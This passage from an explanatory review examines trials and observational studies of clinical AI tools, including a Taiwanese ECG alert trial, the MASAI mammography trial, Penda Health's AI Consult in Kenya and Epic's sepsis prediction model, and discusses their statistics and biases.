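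Physicians received an AI report on each patient in the alert group. They also received a warning message if the patient's score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, which happened for about a tenth of emergency and ward patients. The message included a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*. Physicians treated the control group as usual.

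Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups died, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The upper end of the interval is so close to 1 that the result could easily not have been statistically significant in a slightly smaller trial.

Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts this at about seven lives saved per 100 such patients. With roughly 8,000 patients in each group, the overall difference of 0.7 percentage points is about 56 deaths. About a tenth of each group, or 800 patients, had high-risk ECGs, and seven lives saved per 100 of them is also 56. Nearly all the benefit therefore went to the patients who triggered a warning, as expected if the warnings caused it.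 This makes the subgroup result much more convincing than the one in the kidney trial. Lin's team also planned the comparison in advance, and there was an obvious reason to expect a difference.

Physicians gave high-risk patients more intensive care when they had the warning, but the researchers could not establish which part of that care saved lives. Deaths from heart disease in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. This reduction of more than 90% is based on perhaps 20 deaths, and chance has probably exaggerated it. Even if it is accurate, it accounts for only about two of the seven lives saved per 100 patients, so most of the prevented deaths would have had other causes.

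The ECG warning seems to have been about as unspecific as the kidney alert, so a lack of detailed advice can't fully explain why the kidney alert failed. Two differences between them may matter more. The ECG warning applied to about one patient in ten, whereas the kidney alert popped up every time somebody opened the chart. The ECG warning also gave physicians information they could not easily have worked out themselves, but the creatinine results behind the kidney alert were already in the record. No trial has tested these differences separately.

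Nobody could have predicted the result from the model's accuracy on stored data. In the control group, a high score was also associated with later death from cancer and from sepsis. A model can therefore be very good at identifying people who are about to die even if doctors could save none of them. Only a trial could show that some of these deaths were preventable.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rate the trial as having a low risk of bias. The trial still needs repeating, preferably by people with no financial stake in the software. Thirteen of the trial's researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt it, and the trained model is not public.

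A related Taiwanese trial found no effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes an alert for weak pumping of the heart, tested among 13,631 inpatients. Doctors diagnosed the problem in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% without it, but 30-day deaths were 4.3% and 4.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The software looked for one condition and the follow-up was much shorter than in Lin's trial, so this wasn't a repeat of it. Taj and colleagues rate the Taiwanese trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the main outcome and updated the registry after they had finished collecting data.

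Taj's team found only nine studies that compared a working AI system with ordinary care in general adult medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those, Lin's, was a randomised trial. Evidence that AI changes what clinicians do is much stronger. In an American trial with 598 sepsis patients, the software flagged patients to doctors and messaged a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the AI group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). In a Thai trial with 574 patients, an AI alert raised the share treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median patient got antibiotics only four minutes sooner. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, AI improved clinicians' decisions but produced no measurable benefit, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical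 support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

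A radiologist who reads alone and sees a low score may look less carefully and miss a cancer. That cancer might later appear as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, so the main outcome was interval cancers. For women who had reached their last scheduled screening, the researchers counted cancers diagnosed in the following two years.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

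| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse than standard screening. The researchers decided beforehand that 20% more interval cancers would be too many. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and because the upper limit was just below 1.20, AI met the test for non-inferiority. But the confidence interval includes increases as well as decreases, so the trial has not shown that AI prevents interval cancers. Women in the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts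 only as description.

This is a very good result for a health service short of radiologists. Radiologists did much less reading, the number of women with false alarms did not increase, and the trial ruled out a large rise in missed cancers.

It is less clear whether women benefit from the detection of these extra cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found later at a more dangerous stage, so finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and treatment can only harm the women who have them.

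The expert panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, because a harmless slow-growing tumour could look the same. The next round of screening would be more informative. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that round among women who had AI-supported reading.

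Higher sensitivity doesn't settle the matter either, because sensitivity would rise even if every extra cancer found at screening were harmless. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% because screening found more cancers.

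Stored mammograms could have suggested a larger effect on interval cancers than the trial found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer. If radiologists had acted on every such score, interval cancers might have fallen by nearly half. The trial's best estimate is a fall of 12%, and there may have been no fall. A high score helps only if a radiologist also sees something that justifies calling the woman back. Some cancers leave no visible sign at that stage, so two radiologists re-examined the previous mammograms in an earlier study of 429 interval cancers, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021).

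The software has also changed since the trial. A newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, practically the same as before. On this evidence, the update would do little to reduce interval cancers, the outcome that MASAI measured.

### Tools that doctors stopped using

A tool can also fail because doctors don't open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a system that uses several LLMs to advise emergency doctors. The study included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took about nine minutes less in the unit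 with SHAKED, a difference that chance could explain.

The study does not appear to have been randomised. A registry entry that seems to describe it, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists an observational study in two wings of a hospital in Haifa, Israel. Any differences in patients or staff between the wings could have hidden a benefit or falsely suggested one.

Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%, so a doctor who used it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 39% four hours later and 14% after eight hours. Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue, which may explain the drop within a shift. But doctors begin each shift rested, so fatigue doesn't readily explain a fall over four weeks. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors concluded that the advice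 seldom changed what they did. They were more likely to use the tool in radiology consultations, which suggests that they used it when they thought it was worth the effort.

A large British trial provides firmer evidence that an accurate tool can fail to help because it isn't used. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records heart sounds and an ECG for 15 seconds, and its software checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. Regulators had approved all three algorithms.

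After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The 972 people who used the device examined patients with it 12,725 times, an average of about once a month each. Kelshiker explains in Medcalf, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that use declined in some practices because the stethoscope added steps and did not work well with the electronic records.

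Patients examined with the stethoscope were nearly twice as likely to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure as patients who weren't. Medcalf presents this as a sign that the stethoscope works when doctors use it. But doctors chose which patients to examine with it, and they probably chose people with breathlessness or swollen ankles, who were more likely to have heart failure anyway. Comparing all the patients in the two groups of practices avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no gain. Greater use might have produced a gain, but the trial can't show that it would.

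### Diagnostic software that saved time

Prof. Valmed is an LLM system that European regulators have certified for medical diagnosis. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of the system with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. The trial used three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases instead of real patients, so it belongs with the laboratory experiments even though the product is already on sale. Physicians in the control group could use any resource except an LLM, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

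The physicians first answered without help, then again with either Prof. Valmed or ordinary resources. The share whose leading diagnosis was right rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Physicians using Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

Testing the software alone would have predicted this result, because by itself it gave the right leading diagnosis 33.3% of the time, exactly as often as the physicians who used it. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) argues that the ability such models show on tests does not lead to better decisions by doctors, but on these cases the software showed little ability that could have helped them. There were also only three cases, and a different three might have produced quite different scores for both the software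 and the physicians.

When physicians used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy from 22% to 33%, so the gap between the two widened. A doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may not order the test that would disprove it, and the harm to the patient could outweigh the benefit of the two minutes saved. The control group showed the same pattern, though, so the overconfidence may come from looking something up rather than from AI.

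### Harms that trials miss

Hospital trials, like chatbot trials, include too few people to detect rare harms, and they follow patients too briefly to detect slow ones. Wilson's team followed patients for 14 days and Lin's for 90. MASAI measured cancers for about two years, but it is still too early to know how many of the extra diagnoses were overdiagnosis. The trial also can't show whether radiologists who read far fewer mammograms will still read them as well in ten years, or how well new radiologists will learn.

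Harm to people outside the group that receives the tool is even harder to measure. A pop-up about one patient may delay a doctor who should be treating another. The delay makes the alert look better than it is if the second patient is in the control group, and nobody counts the harm if that patient isn't in the trial. Wilson and colleagues raise the possibility that alerts distract doctors, but they could not test this by comparing individual patients who shared the same doctors.

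Intensive care creates a similar problem because beds are limited, and the ECG alert led physicians to give high-risk patients more intensive care. There is no evidence that patients in Lin's control group lost beds to patients in the alert group. But if they did, some of the difference in deaths came from moving care from one group to the other, and a hospital that used the alert for everyone would gain less than the trial suggests. To detect this, researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals and count deaths among all their patients. Kelshiker's team similarly counted diagnoses among everyone registered at a practice, though doctors examined only a small minority of them with the stethoscope.

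Many trials also leave out patients in other countries. Of the 31 randomised trials in the review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, 27 took place in a single country. Wilson's six hospitals belonged to the same health system and used the same alert, but the results at two of them may still have been very different from those at the other four.

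## One assistant in Kenyan clinics, studied in several ways

The Kenyan trial that found better decisions but no measurable benefit for patients was the third large study of nearly the same tool. The tool, AI Consult, is an LLM built into the patient record at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and a year's internship. The three studies measured different things, and their results suggest different conclusions about whether the tool works.

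### How AI Consult works

In the first version, launched in February 2024, officers clicked a button in the record to get written feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They often didn't click it, and when they did, they often ignored good advice. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

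In the second version, the software sends the record to GPT-4o each time an officer finishes one of the main fields, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It also sends a summary of Kenyan guidelines and some examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red, for serious problems such as missing vital signs, opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

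Some faults appeared only in live use. The tool's replies slowed badly when many officers used it at once. Penda's staff had not seen this in testing and discovered it by watching officers at work. Some officers also wrote up their visits afterwards, so a warning about a medicine could arrive after the patient had gone to collect it.

### Doctors grade the advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked for the fullest kind of feedback. They judged the advice consistent with local guidelines in 1,455 visits (99%). Fifty responses (3.4%) contained invented or inaccurate statements. In one, GPT-4o misread "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision".

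The doctors also found harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine. Only 14 responses fell outside the guidelines, so the same doctors had rated at least 101 of the harmful responses as wholly or mostly following the guidelines. This can happen when an answer follows the guidelines for one disease but fails to mention a more dangerous one.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared fully or partly in the officers' final notes. Officers were much less likely to use advice that would have reduced a risk in their own notes, acting on it in 118 visits, which the researchers put at 22% of the opportunities.

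Officers' apparent preference for bad advice over good may come partly from how the reviewers counted. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions by the assistant, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who ignored such a response would still have the wrong treatment in the final notes. Good advice counted as followed only if the officer changed something, and in 62% of visits the advice led to no change. The re-examination did not cover the 78 minor cases, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

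The 7.8% harm rate also depends on who grades the responses. Penda's quality team had earlier scored 99 responses from the same version and found none harmful. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 99 would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none, so the two groups probably had different standards of harm. If Penda's team counted only what the later reviewers called major safety concerns (2.5% of responses), it would have had about an 8% chance of finding none.

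Penda's staff checked follow-up records and incident reports for the harmful cases and found no patient who had been hurt. But a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in those records. The review also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tool made care better or worse. Someone who read only this review would think that GPT-4o knew a lot of medicine and would worry mainly about its bad advice reaching patients.

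### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom's team, which included OpenAI staff and had funding from OpenAI, studied the second version in almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned the tool to about half the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software generated the alerts but did not display them. OpenAI selected 108 doctors, who read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

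After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than officers without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error per 13.9 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. With errors this common, few can have had serious consequences within days. Penda telephoned patients eight days later, and among those who answered, 4.3% in the group without the tool and 3.8% in the group with it were not feeling better. Chance could explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered.

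The doctors could judge only what the officers had written. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who had always asked about a child's cough, but never recorded the answer, might now record it and seem to have improved. The largest gain was in history-taking, where fuller notes would affect the doctors' judgments most. The doctors also found fewer wrong medicines, which longer notes don't easily explain, so some of the improvement in care was probably real.

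Someone who has examined the patient can judge a plan better than someone who has only read about the case. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a study of another LLM tool at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after the LLM's feedback. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans without knowing which ones were written with the LLM's help, and the researchers also used laboratory tests.

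The gains at Penda also depended on management, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and Penda's efforts to get officers to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, which could easily be chance, and officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion for the tool in each clinic, coached individual officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

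Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but it isn't known whether the officer saw them, because red alerts were not reliably visible in the early weeks. A test of GPT-4o's answers alone would have counted this case as a success. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain in the group without the tool, where alerts were generated but hidden. Those alerts had called for closer examination.

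Taken alone, this study suggests that AI Consult substantially improves care. The public heard much the same, as the 16% and 13% reductions were the headline and *Time* magazine ran the story, according to an opinion article in Devex.

### The trial and its two odds ratios

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began four days after the previous study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version. All of an officer's patients went into the same group, which made it a cluster-randomised trial. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the research.

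The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

From these counts, the odds of failure were 102 to 4,591 with the tool and 94 to 4,560 without it, a crude odds ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. Neither difference is statistically significant.

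This has already produced two conflicting accounts of which group did better. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The previous study had split the officers within each clinic, but the trial's description of its randomisation includes no such step. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to return unwell regardless of who treated them, the group with the tool would have more failures for that reason alone.

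The table shows how this could work. It uses the trial's real patient numbers for two large clinics, but the numbers of failures are invented.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 44 of 1,088 (4.0%) | 20 of 401 (5.0%) |
| Umoja 1 | 3 of 310 (1.0%) | 10 of 723 (1.4%) |
| Both clinics | 47 of 1,398 (3.4%) | 30 of 1,124 (2.7%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse in the total, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. The trial's analysis avoids this by giving each clinic its own underlying failure rate. It also gives each officer one, because a busy officer with unusually sick patients could otherwise distort a whole group's result. The average officer had about 91 patients and two failures, so a few such officers would be enough to distort it.

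Readers can check only part of this explanation. The published table of patients confirms that the groups were very uneven, but the article doesn't give the number of failures at each clinic or for each officer. Eight clinics supplied 70% of the patients with the tool and 32% of those without it. If differences between these eight clinics and the others were the whole explanation, the failure rate without the tool would have to be about 3.4% at the eight and 1.3% at the rest. That is a large gap for clinics in one company, though not an impossible one, and differences between officers could account for some of it.

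Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics. The Kawangware clinic, for example, had only 24 patients without the tool, and the expected number of failures among them is about 0.5, so its estimate must come largely from the other clinics' data. The researchers have promised to release outcome data and code within a year of publication, which should allow others to test the explanation.

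The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the crude one ignores a real imbalance. But the direction of the adjusted difference depends on a statistical model, so it deserves less confidence than a difference visible in the counts. A reader with only the trial would reasonably conclude that AI Consult makes little difference to patients in the short term. However, the trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

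### Missing patients and accidental access

The main analysis leaves out 1,244 of the 10,591 patients who were eligible and had agreed to take part, which is many compared with the 196 failures. The researchers excluded 570 because an officer who had not consented to the trial treated them, which seems reasonable. They excluded another 560 who had seen more than one officer. In 306 of these cases, the officers belonged to different groups. In the other 254, according to the flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues, the officers belonged to the same group, so there was no doubt about which group the patient was in. The article's text still gives possible misclassification as the reason for excluding these patients.

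Patients sometimes saw a second officer for a follow-up review, so this exclusion may have removed people who were not getting better. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them in the group of the first officer they saw. The 254 excluded patients were split almost equally between the groups (130 with the tool and 124 without), which makes a serious bias less likely. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it.

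A configuration error that gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult affected 45 visits. At the trial's failure rate, about one of those visits would be a failure, so the error can hardly have changed the result.

A bigger concern is that some officers in the trial's control group had probably already learned from using the tool, which would make the two groups more alike and any benefit harder to see. Officers had used the first version in 47% of consultations in the summer of 2024, and about half of Penda's officers had the second version until four days before the trial. Korom's team had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of visits that triggered one at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

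### Better notes and neglected alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 of the trial's visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. These results agree with the previous study's, and this time OpenAI did not choose the graders. However, the software let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the graders may sometimes have been rating text that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers also checked particular decisions and found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real change.

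The same panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. Only 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to alerts that met that standard. Officers had presumably not followed the advice in those alerts in full.

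The record review had raised fears that officers would accept bad advice. The trial suggests that the larger problem is officers not acting on good advice, as in the NOHARM experiment with American physicians. Nobody rewarded officers for using the tool in the trial, whereas most of the gains in the previous study had coincided with Penda's campaign. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would not by itself make officers act on advice that was already good.

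The 71.6% may overstate the problem, because the panel had not met the patients. An officer surveyed in the previous study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Officers may also know that a drug is out of stock or that a patient can't pay for a test.

Treatment failure may have been a poor measure of any improvement in officers' decisions. Many of the conditions seen in clinics clear up whatever the officer does. Patients may also judge their care by whether they got medicine. In the previous study, patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). If an officer follows the tool's advice and refuses a needless antibiotic, the patient may therefore return, which could count as a treatment failure.

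### Whether the tool "was safe"

Agweyu and colleagues write in the trial's summary that LLM assistance "was safe", but later in the article they write that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". The results support the second statement. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). The tool could therefore have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them.

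Reviewers examined each serious event and attributed none to AI Consult. But with none among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600, or about 250 serious harms in Penda's 400,000 visits each year. This limit assumes that reviewers can recognise a harm the tool caused, which is hard if the tool merely distracted an officer. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral.

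The panel's safety check covered only red alerts, but a green tick beside a wrong treatment could also do harm by reassuring the officer. In the previous study, doctors found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green. They graded strictly, and many of those errors were probably minor. None of the three studies tested whether a green tick makes officers less likely to look for mistakes themselves.

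## Observational studies of systems in use

Few hospitals run a randomised trial before they adopt an AI system. More often they start using it, and researchers, who did not choose which patients it covered, later study how it performed. There are three main types of these studies.

Researchers can externally validate a system before its release or once it is in use. The main bias comes from how they define the disease and which predictions they count, because the result depends on both choices.

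A before-and-after comparison measures care in the months before a tool is introduced and in the months after. Anything else that changed between the two periods can look like an effect of the tool, as with the kidney alerts.

In direct observation, researchers visit clinics, watch people work and ask them about it. The main bias is that people often behave differently when someone is watching. Researchers can also only visit a few sites, and these may not resemble the rest.

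### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' medical record software serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone outside the company had independently evaluated it, as Sánchez notes.

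*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them (7%) with sepsis. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught 33% of the cases, which is better than the roughly 18% that alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught, but not by much. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

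The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Alerts are meant for these patients, but only one in 38 stays with an alert involved such a patient.

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers used a "hypothetical configuration" and ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Epic said that the researchers' threshold was low, which would suit a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

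The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it already missed, and its AUROC would not have changed. The threshold was also realistic, since a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen it from within the range that Epic recommended. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better, because an alert should be judged by what it adds to the care that patients already get. But the alerts could have helped those patients only if staff kept taking them seriously when so few were useful.

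Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which don't show precisely whether or when a patient had it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed that a sepsis model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when its predictions are made. Across 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture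 or a lactate test, all signs that somebody already suspected sepsis.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had taken at least one of those steps before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model had partly learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. If a doctor worries about a patient and orders tests, the orders go into the record and the score rises. Such a model can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

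### The revised model

Epic started work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own patients.

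Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest evaluation of the new version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained the model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to have largely overcome the fault that Kamran's team found.

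False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The old version's performance also varied, and was worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

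The study may make the new version look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model gave no reliable warning for those patients. The alerts were also live during the study, and treatment prompted by a prediction can distort the model's measured accuracy.

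Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by running a retrained copy in silent mode at nine hospitals in Massachusetts. They compared one set of predictions with three standard definitions of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, the definitions identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the model's AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A vendor or a critic could therefore change the result considerably by choosing a different definition.

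The choice of patients matters even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, hardly any of whom had sepsis. These people are easy to tell apart from very sick patients, so including them raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The mix of patients may also help explain the differences between Wong's four sites, because the model did best at the hospital system where half of all encounters lasted five hours or less.

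Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the same model from the perspective of someone who receives its alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only each patient's highest score. On 31,951 Boston-area hospitalisations during which the model ran in silent mode, that method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

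The hour-by-hour figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but 0.62 is probably too low for many hospitals. This copy of the model had not been retrained on local patients. Wong's and Dutta's teams also scored individual predictions, using different methods, and mostly found AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.85 over similar periods.

The studies also disagree about a common remedy for too many alerts, silencing the alarm for eight hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. In Tuttle's data, silencing lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and silencing the alarm at that point can suppress a later, correct alert.

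By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. None of these evaluations measured whether either version saves lives. A hospital that upgrades can therefore reasonably expect better predictions, but it would have to check for itself whether patients benefit.

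### Colonoscopy before and after AI

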